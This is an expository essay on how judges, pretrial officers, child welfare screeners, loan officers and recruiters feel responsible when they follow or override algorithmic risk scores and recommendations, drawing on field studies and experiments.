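Judges sometimes override a recommendation for reasons other than disagreement. In the Virginia sentencing data, 58 percent of low-risk offenders did not get the alternative sentence that the tool recommended. Individual judges gave alternatives to between 7 and 85 percent of low-risk offenders. Three-quarters of the judges surveyed described local alternatives as less than adequate or virtually non-existent. A judge who sends someone to prison because the county has no treatment programme has overridden the recommendation, but may well agree with it. She might feel responsible for the sentence,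 or she might blame whoever failed to fund the programme.

### The officer who prepares the score

Riley interviewed 74 people involved in the pretrial process, including 48 in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Only one of the Virginia interviewees was a judge, so the study mainly shows how responsibility looks to the people who work on a case before it reaches the judge.

Officers disagreed about whether to override recommendations. One thought they should never do it, because "the tool will give you the best result" if officers use it properly. Another overrode recommendations so often that the state questioned him. Some officers overrode recommendations to release people addicted to drugs because they feared that these defendants would go home and die. The tool's definition of public safety covered missed court dates and new arrests, but these officers also felt responsible for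 what might happen to the defendant.

Other officers worried about the consequences for themselves. One said that if a defendant faced a rape charge, the officer would recommend detention even when the tool recommended release. "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me," the officer said. The officer reasoned that if the defendant then committed another rape, nobody could say that the pretrial agency had supported letting him go.

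So overriding can be a way to avoid responsibility. It works for this officer because the officer is recommending detention and someone else makes the final decision. A judge who overrides the same recommendation also avoids the risk that a released defendant commits a crime, but she can't pass the decision to anyone else at the hearing. If the judge accepts the officer's advice, the defendant stays in jail because the officer was cautious.

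Officers can also disown the recommendations they follow. One agency put a disclaimer on every report, explaining that the recommendation came automatically from the tool and did not reflect the opinion of anyone at the agency. It adopted this policy after prosecutors made officers feel personally to blame for recommendations, mostly in cases of domestic violence or sexual offences against children.

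The officers didn't choose the formula, so the disclaimer is partly fair. But they decide what counts as a job or a history of drug abuse, so "automatically generated" understates their part in the result. Virginia's rules may encourage this way of thinking, because officers have to write a justification when they override the tool but don't have to say whether they agree when they follow it.

A judge who receives such a report knows that no officer is vouching for the recommendation. If she tells the court that a validated tool guided her decision, both she and the officer have cited the tool, even though the officer supplied its inputs and she signed the order. Both may still feel responsible. Riley and Esthappan did not pair officers and judges from the same case, so their interviews can't show how much responsibility each would accept if a release ended badly.

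However, judges seem to regard the score as partly the work of a person. In one of the four counties Esthappan studied, judges were largely unfamiliar with the officers who prepared the scores and were more sceptical of the scores than judges elsewhere. Judges' trust may depend partly on knowing the officer who filled in the form, even if that officer would say the recommendation came from the computer.

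## Child welfare workers who must use a risk score

In child welfare, the worker who runs the risk score and the supervisor who makes the decision belong to the same agency, whereas Virginia's pretrial officers could leave the final decision to a judge in a different institution. The software may also have already selected an answer for the worker and supervisor. Researchers have learned a good deal about what these workers think the score misses but much less about how responsible they feel, so the evidence again comes mostly from what people did and how they described the job.

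### One call in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports about children to investigate. Suppose a neighbour phones the county's hotline to say that two children, aged six and nine, are often outside after dark in dirty clothes.

The screener first has to work out which kind of report this is. State law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, so the score can't affect those cases. For reports of neglect, truancy or drug use by parents, the county can choose whether to investigate. The neighbour's call is one of these discretionary reports, which made up about 82 percent of the total after the tool was introduced, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase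 2]* (2024).

The screener checks the family's names against county records and runs the tool, which estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. This family scores 19 on a scale of 1 to 20, largely because the separated parents have reported each other many times.

The most detailed recent account of what happens next comes from Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's Department of Human Services.

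| Score and children | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", with no number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12, with all children aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Don't investigate |
| Anything else | The score | None |

So the screener never sees the score of 19. The application has already selected an investigation as the default, the screener makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides whether to override the default. If the county does investigate, the investigator doesn't see the score either. These rules date from April 2024 and may have changed. Allegheny County DHS's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use but gives no cut-offs.

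The tool's first version, which the county used until late 2018, labeled the riskiest families "mandatory screen-in" ("screen in" means investigate). *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) explains that supervisors could still override this if they documented their reasons. The county's 2024 account doesn't mention written reasons, but it says that supervisors regularly override the defaults.

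The name "mandatory" was misleading. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the flag only made investigation the default and did not oblige anyone to investigate. The name could still have affected how responsible people felt. One of the Dutch cardiologists thought that a strict directive would relieve him of responsibility, and a supervisor who took "mandatory" literally might have felt the same.

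Supervisors often overrode mandatory flags. Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors screened out 21 percent of the children with a mandatory flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) puts the figure at 34 percent of cases, and the county's own figures imply 39 percent of reports. The periods and units differ, which probably explains some of the gap. Even the lowest figure is above the 15 percent limit that Virginia's guidelines set on overrides by pretrial officers.

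### What workers know that the score doesn't

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched and interviewed nine Allegheny screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Most of the workers' reasons for disagreeing with the tool were facts about a family that it could not access.

In one case, workers overrode a score that seemed high mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they chose to investigate despite a low score because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a relative staying with the family. Screeners also discounted what they called retaliation reports, in which feuding parents keep reporting each other and push up the score.

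The tool includes the current allegation only as a category, such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict". A supervisor said the decision to override depends on "what's being reported and what the allegations are", which a category can't capture.

Screeners have more of this knowledge than supervisors do. The screener has spoken to the caller and perhaps to others connected with the case, while the supervisor, even with full formal authority over the decision, relies mostly on the screener's report. The two supervisors whom Kawakami and colleagues observed made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes.

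A recommendation is also more clearly the screener's own when the screener settled on it before seeing the score. Cheng and colleagues describe screeners who made their recommendation first and then ran the tool. In the process that Kawakami and colleagues describe, screeners use the score, along with other information, to make the recommendation.

Neither screeners nor supervisors knew much about how the tool works. The county publishes its methods but told its workers little, because it feared that they would alter the inputs to get the score they wanted. So the workers experimented by guessing scores before running the tool, and sometimes by leaving a relative out of the calculation to see how much that person affected the score. They seem to have wanted only to understand the tool, unlike the Virginia officer who adjusted defendants' answers.

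Not telling workers how a tool produces its risk scores makes it harder to hold them accountable. A supervisor can explain why she thinks a family is safe, but not why the tool rated it high risk. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) found that child welfare workers who use algorithms daily stress the need to explain the algorithms to each other and to policymakers.

### Pressure to agree

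Some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it. They also thought the county discounted their feedback. Allegheny County DHS reports these complaints in its review of the research, but concludes that the county has used the tool "without overriding human participation".

The frequent overrides only partly support the county's conclusion. They show that workers didn't follow the tool blindly, but a supervisor can feel pressure to follow it and still override it, and a screener can give in to that pressure without it showing in the records. The county also plans to give staff individual feedback on overrides that may have improved or weakened the tool's performance. That could help them learn, but workers who already feel pressure may see the feedback as more pressure.

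A screener who goes along with a decision they disagree with might still feel responsible for the effects of an unnecessary investigation on the family. Kawakami and colleagues list workers' experience, their views of the tool, fairness and possible improvements among their main interview topics, but not responsibility for decisions that workers disagreed with.

The division of labour also makes such a question harder to ask. If a screener advises against an investigation and her supervisor orders one, the screener disagrees with a decision she didn't make, so a researcher would have to ask her separately about her recommendation and about the outcome.

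### When the scores were wrong

During the tool's first year and a half, a fault sometimes made it treat parts of a family's history as zero, so workers saw some scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They had records of decisions but no interviews, so their study can't show whether anyone felt pressured or responsible.

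The workers investigated 66 percent of all the cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. They did better when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. When scores were too high, the investigation rate differed clearly only in the top score group.

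Caution may explain part of this pattern. A worker needed no special approval to investigate a family with a low score, but needed a supervisor's agreement to dismiss a flagged family. The pattern may also have a simpler explanation, since the fault mostly wiped out information and a worker who opened the family's file could see something worrying that the score had missed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can catch a tool's mistakes if they are free to contradict it. The results support this, but the workers could have caught mistakes without knowing it. A screener who read the file and recommended an investigation may not have felt that she was rejecting advice.

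It is also uncertain whether newer workers would do as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers they studied had learned to make these decisions without a score. Four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed had never done the job without the tool.

### Racial gaps and two senses of "responsible"

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule under which the county would investigate every discretionary report that scored 15 or more, and no others.

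| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The choice of 15 makes the tool look worse than most other cut-offs would, but the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off the researchers tried. The finding is compatible with Rittenhouse (2026), which concludes that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations and removals. This study compares workers who have the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse compares them with the period before the tool was introduced.

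GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the researchers, concludes, "Whether they acted intentionally or not, workers were responsible for reducing racial disparities". Here "responsible" means only that the workers caused the reduction.

The post's example suggests that a worker could reduce the gap without thinking about race. The worker in the example looked at the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents are more likely to have old records that raise the score, ignoring those records would narrow the gap.

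The comparison also overstates how often workers knowingly disagreed with the tool. Until December 2017, workers saw faulty scores in some cases. Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores throughout, so some apparent disagreements were with scores the workers never saw.

### A score without a mandate in Colorado

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a field experiment with an agency in a Colorado county, where the risk score came with no cut-off and no default. The agency's teams of about five, including at least one supervisor, meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They read out each allegation, look up the family's history and must decide unanimously whether to investigate.

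Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned families to have a score available or not. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score resembled Allegheny's and also ran from 1 to 20, but teams could choose whether to consult it and faced no professional consequences for ignoring it. Their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

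The main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries. Children whose teams had access to the score did slightly better on this index, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, but this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the way they combined them, so the result for the index is promising but not conclusive.

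The teams achieved this without simply following the score. They investigated about the same share of families with it as without it, and no larger a share of high-scoring families. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on what the caller had reported. Their simulations suggest that a rule forcing teams to investigate high-scoring families would have done worse.

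The experiment didn't measure how responsible workers felt, but it shows that a score may improve decisions even when workers don't have to follow it. The experiment can't show whether Allegheny's default makes decisions better or worse, because the two counties also differ in other ways, including who takes part in the decision.

### Other agencies, and some that gave up their tools

There is little evidence from caseworkers elsewhere. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) is an ethnography of a Wisconsin agency where staff used two algorithms under pressure from legislation and their own organisation. The 2020 review also describes workers' frustration at being pressed to use algorithms to make decisions more uniform. It found only one study that asked child welfare workers about their concerns and needs.

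Los Angeles County and Illinois abandoned privately developed risk-scoring tools after short trials because of high error rates and opaque methods, according to Cheng and colleagues. Los Angeles later turned to the team that had built Allegheny County's tool. Oregon also dropped its tool, and Grimon and Mills cite that decision when discussing worries that such algorithms build in existing bias.

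These withdrawals were a missed opportunity if nobody questioned the staff, because a worker who has made the same kind of decision with a score and then without one is unusually well placed to say whether the score changed how responsible she felt.

### Who owns the decision about the neighbour's call

The screener looking into the neighbour's report learns that most of the earlier reports came from the parents' custody dispute. Nothing suggests that the children are in danger now, so she recommends no investigation. The supervisor has to choose between that recommendation and the default, which is to investigate.

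| Person | What she decides | What she must justify | What she could say she owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | What to record and recommend | Her recommendation, to the supervisor | The account of the family and the advice |
| Supervisor | Whether to investigate | An override, in writing under the first version's rules | The decision, whichever way it goes |
| County official who set the rules | The cut-off of 18 and the default | The policy, to the public | The fact that a minor allegation starts out as an investigation |
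| Investigator | What the visit shows | Her findings | The assessment, but not the choice to visit |

If the supervisor overrides the default and one of the children is later badly hurt, the records will show the high-risk flag and who overrode it. The screener's advice contributed to that decision, but she could point out that she had no power to close the case.

If the supervisor accepts the default instead, an investigator visits and finds two healthy children and an upset mother. Unlike a judge who detains a defendant, the agency can find out that its caution was unnecessary. But everyone involved has an excuse. The screener advised against the visit, the supervisor followed the county's default, and the county left her free to override it. The supervisor's excuse is the weakest, because supervisors regularly override the default and she could have done so too. She could fairly say, however,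 that the county made it easier to approve the visit than to refuse it.

The same family's case would probably have caused less trouble in the Colorado county. Before the trial, staff there trained on examples, including one of a child with a long history and a high score. They were taught not to investigate such a case if the new allegation didn't amount to abuse or neglect under state law. The team of about five people would have seen the score, discussed the dirty clothes and agreed to close the case without overriding anything, so any mistake would have been a shared one.

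## Recruiters and credit officers who decide with screening and scoring systems

A child welfare supervisor in Allegheny County who disagrees with the tool can still close the case. Some loan officers can't overrule their software. They type in a customer's details and announce its decision. Officers at other lenders can depart from the score, and recruiters who see a ranking of applicants usually make the final choice. In both lending and hiring, the software can also take away the credit for choosing well, a subject that hardly came up among doctors and judges.

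### Loan consultants who announce the result

For *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), Strich, Mayer and Fiedler interviewed 64 people in 2019, of whom 39 were loan consultants at a large German bank. (The University of Passau describes about the same number of interviews as interviews with 60 loan consultants, but the rest were with managers and with staff of the company that supplied the bank's lending software.)

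The supplier's first tool recommended decisions that consultants could change or ignore. A version launched in 2017, called CleverLoan in the paper, decides on private loans of up to $100,000 and sets their terms, and consultants can't overrule it.

Strich and colleagues illustrate the change with Tim, a customer who wants $80,000 to renovate his house, and Sarah, a consultant who has known him for years. In the past, Sarah would have noticed his overdrafts and his unpaid loan from another bank, and lent him the money anyway. Now she enters his details into CleverLoan, which rejects the application within minutes because he has too much debt. Even if Tim offered to pay more interest, Sarah would have to refuse.

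| | No tool | Advisory tool | CleverLoan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Sarah | Sarah, after seeing a recommendation | The software |
| What Sarah can change | The decision and the terms | The decision, by departing from the recommendation | Only the data she enters |
| What she has to explain to Tim | Her own decision | Her own decision | The software's decision |

Experienced consultants mostly disliked the new system. One said they used to make the final decision and now felt "more like a data entry assistant". Others had seen themselves as "creative artists" who made customers' dreams come true. The decisions were no longer theirs, and some thought they had lost status too. In the quotations that Strich and colleagues chose, experienced consultants miss their authority and flexibility, but nobody mentions missing responsibility for bad loans.

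The paper's most dramatic quotation, about a consultant who could once lend a million euros "all on my own", warrants some caution. The supplier's former chief executive said it when describing how he thought consultants felt, and the sum is far above CleverLoan's limit.

Newer consultants were much happier. Many had come from the bank's service desk and could not have worked as loan consultants without the software. One explained that the system makes the decision, "and thus you can't actually make mistakes". This is the closest any quoted consultant comes to talking about feeling responsible. It is also fairly accurate, since someone who can't approve or refuse a loan has no lending decision to answer for, although they could still make other mistakes, such as mistyping an income.

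Strich and colleagues say that newer consultants avoid responsibility by referring unhappy customers to the system, and call this "responsibility transfer". The name is slightly misleading, because the bank had already given the decision to the software. The consultant they quote liked being able to show the customer the rejection and avoid a long discussion, but we can't tell from this whether the consultant felt answerable for the refusal.

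Consultants still had to account for the decision to the customer. CleverLoan gave them a guideline with an explanation to pass on, but only a few people at the supplier knew how it reached its decisions. One newer consultant admitted trouble explaining rejections convincingly. Experienced consultants claimed they could do this better than their new colleagues, although they had no access to the algorithm either.

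The two groups may also have disagreed for reasons unrelated to responsibility. The software gave service staff a better job and made an expert's training less valuable, so each group had an obvious reason to like or dislike it. The interviews took place after the change, so the experienced consultants described their old role from memory.

### Changing the data to change the decision

Some experienced consultants got around CleverLoan by entering false information. The system rejects customers who have only recently moved to Germany, but it doesn't necessarily check how long they have lived there. One consultant said that changing one year to two "easily tricks the system". Another described outsmarting it when a customer seemed nice, perhaps subconsciously "to get back a certain capability".

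The Virginia pretrial officer who adjusted defendants' answers could also have overridden the recommendation openly, whereas the German consultants had no official way to disagree. If a consultant changes the data so that CleverLoan approves a loan it would have refused, and the customer then defaults, the consultant has helped to cause the loss, but the records show an approval by CleverLoan. Strich and colleagues write that these consultants altered small details so that nobody could accuse them of deliberate deception. The consultants regained some influence over lending decisions without becoming openly accountable for it.

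The supplier can see when a consultant changes an entry after a rejection. Its former chief executive said that it usually does nothing when only one consultant does this, partly because some changes correct honest mistakes, but that it responds to clusters of manipulation in a branch. He added that the bank bears any financial loss. The bank had introduced CleverLoan partly because it blamed consultants' inconsistent and subjective decisions for its high default rate. Consultants who falsify entries still make partly subjective decisions, but no longer have to justify them.

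### Credit committees that expected a score

A score that leaves the decision to people can make them more willing to decide. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested this at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small businesses. Its loan officers collect most of the information themselves, for example by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunchtime. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then discusses the application. If the members can't agree, they refer it to a regional manager or send the officer to collect more information.

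For four months, the researchers randomly assigned applications in eight branches to one of three procedures:

1. The committee decided without a score.
2. The committee saw a score, which estimated the risk of default, before deciding.
3. The committee made a provisional decision, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards and could then change its mind.

Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11 percent of applications. Having a score reduced this by 4.6 percentage points. Referrals to the regional manager fell by about half, and requests for more information by about a quarter.

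Committees using the third procedure made three-quarters of their improvement before they saw the score, and they almost never changed a provisional decision after seeing it. Most of the improvement therefore came from expecting to see the score rather than from the information in it.

Paravisini and Schoar suggest that a score may embolden committee members because they can use it to justify the loan if the borrower defaults. But they acknowledge they can't identify the exact mechanism. Another possibility is that members prepare more carefully when a score is about to show whether their assessment was reasonable.

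Committee members may feel less answerable for a default if they see the score as an excuse, and more answerable if they see it as a check on their work. Committees spent longer on applications with a score, although the difference was statistically clear only for the third procedure. This fits the view of the score as a check slightly better, but committees might also have taken longer because they were trying to settle difficult cases that they would otherwise have referred.

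Either way, the result counts against the idea that people who have a score simply leave the decision to someone or something else. When they had a score, these committees kept decisions that they would otherwise have passed to a regional manager, who is a more obvious choice for sharing responsibility than a score.

BancaMia's bonuses may have encouraged committees to refer difficult cases to the regional manager. Members earned bonuses for the number, size and performance of the branch's loans, even when the manager had made the decision, so they could avoid a hard decision and still be paid for a good loan. Concern for their reputation could have discouraged this, because a committee that referred every case would be unlikely to impress anyone.

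The experiment can't show how committee members felt about following or overriding advice, because the score was only a prediction. Committees also rejected almost no applications. In the group without scores, they turned down 0.3 percent of the applications they decided and mostly adjusted loan sizes.

### Lenders who could adjust the recommendation

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied a case in which lenders did receive a recommendation. Their 428 lenders were businesses that let other businesses buy goods on credit. All of them subscribed to a service that used machine learning to score each customer and recommend a credit limit. The researchers randomly gave half of the lenders an on-screen slider, with an instruction to raise or lower the limit to reflect their expertise and private information. (Costello was on the scoring company's advisory board.)

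Lenders without a slider could still lend more or less than the recommended amount, but the slider made doing so easier and more official. Deviations from the recommendation grew 18 percent more among lenders who had the slider.

| Type of customer | Result for lenders with the slider |
|---|---|
| Private firms with no public accounts or social media | Better credit risk than lenders without it |
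| Public firms, and private firms on social media | No clear difference |
| Customers that several lenders were competing for | Worse credit risk, but more future sales |

On average, lenders' increases to credit limits were much larger than their cuts. Costello and colleagues think discretion may be particularly useful for spotting customers with potential and winning more of their business. The Virginia pretrial officer, by contrast, overrode recommendations to avoid blame. A lender who raises a customer's limit also takes a risk, but can point to a success if the customer pays and orders more, whereas a judge is unlikely to get any attention for releasing a defendant who then stays out of trouble.

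The lenders' wish for recognition could therefore push their overrides in the opposite direction from a judge's fear of blame. This explanation is tentative because Costello and colleagues couldn't observe the lenders' individual incentives and didn't ask the lenders how responsible they felt.

### When a lender's own judgment helps

Lenders who want more discretion don't necessarily use it well. *Rise of the Machines* (2024) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate than loans approved by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex and risky ones.

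This result is consistent with the slider experiment, because a person can be worse than the software overall and still know something useful about a particular customer. The car lender compared an algorithm with people, whereas Costello and colleagues compared an algorithm's recommendations with the same recommendations plus more human adjustment.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, find a similar pattern at a company that lends to small businesses in China. Its loan officers receive AI recommendations and make the final decisions. They add more to profits when a decision depends on soft information, which is hard to record or verify, and less when their own interests conflict with the company's.

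Such conflicts also suggest a less sympathetic explanation for the false entries at the German bank. Slides for *Rise of the Machines* cite earlier research showing that loan officers have incentives to manipulate hard information, such as recorded figures, to get applications approved. A consultant who changes a customer's data may want to regain some professional influence, help someone they like, or make the sale.

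ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. These results don't show whether the officers felt more responsible for the loans, since an officer can examine a recommendation more carefully without feeling more responsible for the outcome.

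The Chinese company would be a good place to ask loan officers how responsible they feel. According to the slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made all its loan decisions from 2016 to 2020, AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have since made them with AI advice. Anyone who worked there throughout could compare having full discretion, having none and getting some back, whereas the German consultants could describe only losing it.

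### Rankings shown before or after a first choice

A German laboratory experiment on hiring, cited by *Check the box!*, tested felt responsibility more directly. Its 122 participants, 71 percent of them students, imagined that they were hiring sales managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, they listened to short recordings by six applicants and chose one.

One group received no help, and another saw a computer's ranking of the applicants before listening to them. A third made an initial choice, then saw the ranking and could change that choice. Participants rated statements such as "I feel responsible for the outcome of this hiring decision" from 1 to 7.

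The researchers expected people who saw the ranking first to feel less responsible, but found no significant difference between the groups. With its sample size, the study had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

However, participants who saw the ranking after making a choice were more satisfied with their decisions than the others, and their confidence in their ability to select staff grew more. The ranking matched their initial choice 84 percent of the time, so they usually decided for themselves and then saw their choice confirmed. Those who saw the ranking first could also have used it to check their own judgment, but they may have felt that they were only confirming the computer's answer.

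The timing of a ranking might change how much credit people give themselves without changing how answerable they feel. The experiment can't establish this because it measured satisfaction and confidence, which aren't quite the same as feeling that a good choice was one's own achievement. A participant might be more satisfied simply because the computer had reassured them.

There are also good reasons not to apply the result directly to working recruiters. The ranking was always right, the task became so easy that nearly everyone chose a top applicant by the end, and the students went on to the next round without having to work with the person they had hired. A recruiter who follows a ranking and hires someone unsuitable may have to explain the choice to an unhappy manager for months.

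### Telling recruiters that they are responsible

Employers might try to prevent careless use of a ranking by reminding recruiters that the decision is theirs. *Check the box!* tested this with people who used an AI dashboard to select job applicants. Some received only general information about the system, some were also warned that it could make errors, and some were told they were responsible for the decision.

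The warning about errors led people to check the applicants' information more thoroughly. The message about responsibility had no such effect, although the researchers had expected it to. More thorough checking was associated with choosing more suitable applicants.

Imposing accountability on pilots didn't significantly change their performance either, although Liu and Wu's physicians did better when they saw a mention of responsibility on screen at the moment they disagreed with the AI. A general reminder may have little effect because it doesn't tell a recruiter what to check, whereas a warning about errors gives her a reason to look for them. She may also already believe that she is responsible and see no reason to behave differently when told so.

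Feeling responsible may still affect checking, because the message told people that they were responsible but did not necessarily make them feel it.

### Credit for a good choice

Industrial psychologists have long observed that hiring managers like methods that let them show their expertise, such as unstructured interviews, even though combining information with a fixed formula can produce better decisions. Nolan and colleagues argued in 2016 that managers may feel less responsible when they use a standardised or automated procedure, because some of the credit for the result goes to the procedure. Managers may then worry about their reputation, since a good hire no longer shows that they are good judges of people.

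The fear of losing credit gives recruiters a reason to resist a ranking even if it would protect them from blame. *Check the box!* describes some studies in which people who select staff think AI could make the process fairer and more efficient, and others in which they seem to prefer recommendations from human colleagues. Fear of losing credit could contribute to that preference, although recruiters might also trust their colleagues more than AI.

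Credit for good decisions may matter especially in lending and hiring because choosing well is a large part of being good at the job, and successes are visible when a borrower repays or a new employee does well. Doctors also take pride in a correct diagnosis, but the interviews with them were mostly about who would answer for a mistake. Asking the experienced German consultants only about mistakes would have missed much of what they felt they had lost.

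Credit and blame need not change by the same amount. A loan officer who follows a favourable score may think that a repaid loan shows that the software is good, but that a default shows she should have looked more closely. If she lends despite a poor score, she might see a repaid loan as her own success. A consultant who only announces the result deserves little credit or blame for either outcome.

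A lender could check this by asking officers "How far was this result due to your judgment?" about both repaid and defaulted loans. It should ask separately how far they feel answerable for each loan, because an officer can feel answerable for a decision she takes no pride in. Both questions should cover some loans where the officer departed from the score.

Even this comparison would leave out the customers whom the officer turned away. Like a judge who detains a defendant, she rarely learns whether she was right. She therefore can't get much credit or blame for refusing a loan, and has to approve loans to be credited with a success.

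## Why overriding can feel more responsible than following

A loan officer who lends despite a poor score may take more credit if the customer repays, but may also feel worse if the customer defaults. The claim that overriding feels more responsible than following is about bad outcomes. It can mean that, after the same harm, professionals who departed from the advice feel more responsible than those who followed it, or that onlookers hold them more responsible.

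Each version needs its own evidence, because the person who feels worse about a decision may not be the one other people blame more. *Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986) describes two drivers who each picked up a hitch-hiker and got robbed. Mr Jones almost never picks up hitch-hikers, while Mr Smith often does. Of the 138 people asked, 88 percent expected Jones to feel more regret, but 77 percent expected other people to criticise Smith more. Similarly, a radiologist who rarely overrides the software might feel worse about a bad override than a colleague who overrides it every week, but other people might criticise the colleague more.

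Most of the evidence is about how onlookers view professionals, such as ratings of physicians who accept or reject AI advice and public blame of judges. There is less evidence about how responsible professionals themselves feel, and some of it contradicts the claim that overriding feels more responsible than following.

### An experiment on following and defying advice

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, 60 people chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Before choosing, they received written advice to be selfish, written advice to be generous, or no advice. The advice came from another person or from OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

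A representative sample of 633 American adults then judged every combination of advice and choice. They divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (decision-maker fully responsible) to 100 (adviser fully responsible). The table shows the average scores. The scores for defied AI advice were calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Choice | Adviser | Decision-maker followed the advice | Decision-maker defied the advice |
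|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Human | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Generous | AI | 35.0 | 18.4 |
| Selfish | Human | 37.8 | 15.9 |
| Selfish | AI | 35.7 | 16.6 |

The evaluators assigned advisers about twice as much responsibility when the decision-maker followed the advice as when they didn't. They assigned an AI adviser slightly less responsibility than a human one, but only when the decision-maker followed the advice. The evaluators had read that the AI worked rather like predictive text on a phone, so they might judge a medical system differently.

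The evaluators could also spend up to 20 points of their own to punish the decision-maker. They spent an average of 5.4 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice, 4.3 on those who had followed selfish advice and 6.1 on those who had rejected generous advice. So following selfish advice reduced the punishment, and rejecting generous advice increased it. A full explanation has to account for both changes. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no clear difference.

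Evaluators spent about half a point more punishing people who were generous despite selfish advice than people who followed generous advice. The difference is small, but it suggests that some people dislike defiance in itself, since those who defied selfish advice hadn't ignored a reminder to behave well. People who were selfish despite generous advice had ignored one, and evaluators may have punished them for that too.

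The experiment is only indirect evidence about professionals. The evaluators were lay people, the choices were selfish or generous, and the decision-makers had no training or professional duty to weigh the advice. The responsibility ratings were also exploratory, so they need replication.

### What people say they would feel

In *AI Advisor or Human Expert*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska come closer to testing the claim about feelings. They asked 212 people to imagine losing out on a plane ticket, a winter jacket or an investment after following or rejecting advice. Average regret on a 5-point scale was 4.03 after following the advice and 4.00 after rejecting it. Rejecting the advice produced more regret than following it only for the investment (4.33 compared with 4.02).

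Their measure of regret combined a question about having made a different choice with one about personal responsibility. Its low reliability implies that answers to the two questions correlated at only about 0.15 to 0.34. People who think "if only I had chosen differently" may therefore not feel particularly responsible, so a study of regret can't replace a study of felt responsibility.

It is also unclear whether advice from a machine makes people feel less responsible than advice from a person. *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019) found that it did when participants imagined following a suggestion that turned out badly. The onlookers in the punishment experiment leaned slightly the other way, and an earlier experiment cited in that paper found no difference in how people themselves felt. Beretta and colleagues had no group that rejected the suggestion, so their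 result can't show whether overriding feels worse.

### Five explanations

One explanation is that overriding means acting against a default, while following leaves it in place. Kahneman and Miller describe two investors who each missed out on $1,200, one by switching shares and the other by deciding not to switch. Of 138 people, 92 percent thought the investor who switched would feel more regret. People usually find it easier to imagine that they hadn't acted than that they had.

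A study could adapt the vignettes in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) to test whether overriding feels more responsible because the person acts or because they depart from the recommendation. In one vignette, a driver, Hank, fails to override a self-driving car that is about to kill a man. In another, he overrides the car and causes the death himself. Hank both acts and departs from the car's choice in the second case, so comparing the two can't show which matters. In a further version, the car could advise Hank to steer and he could do nothing. If acting is what matters, he should feel less responsible for ignoring that advice than for grabbing the wheel.

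Kahneman and Miller's norm theory gives a broader explanation. People find an event abnormal when they can easily imagine it happening differently, and a bad outcome upsets them more when its cause was abnormal. In one study, people read about a man who died in a road accident and completed the sentence "If only...". Of those who changed his route or the time he left work, more than 80 percent replaced the unusual detail with the usual one. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports that a study of 684 participants replicated the finding that people associate exceptional behaviour with stronger regret.

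If overriding is rare, a radiologist who does it can easily think "if only I had followed the recommendation". The same override should trouble her less in a department where everyone dismisses false alarms daily. Supervisors in Allegheny County override so many high-risk flags that overriding one may not feel unusual.

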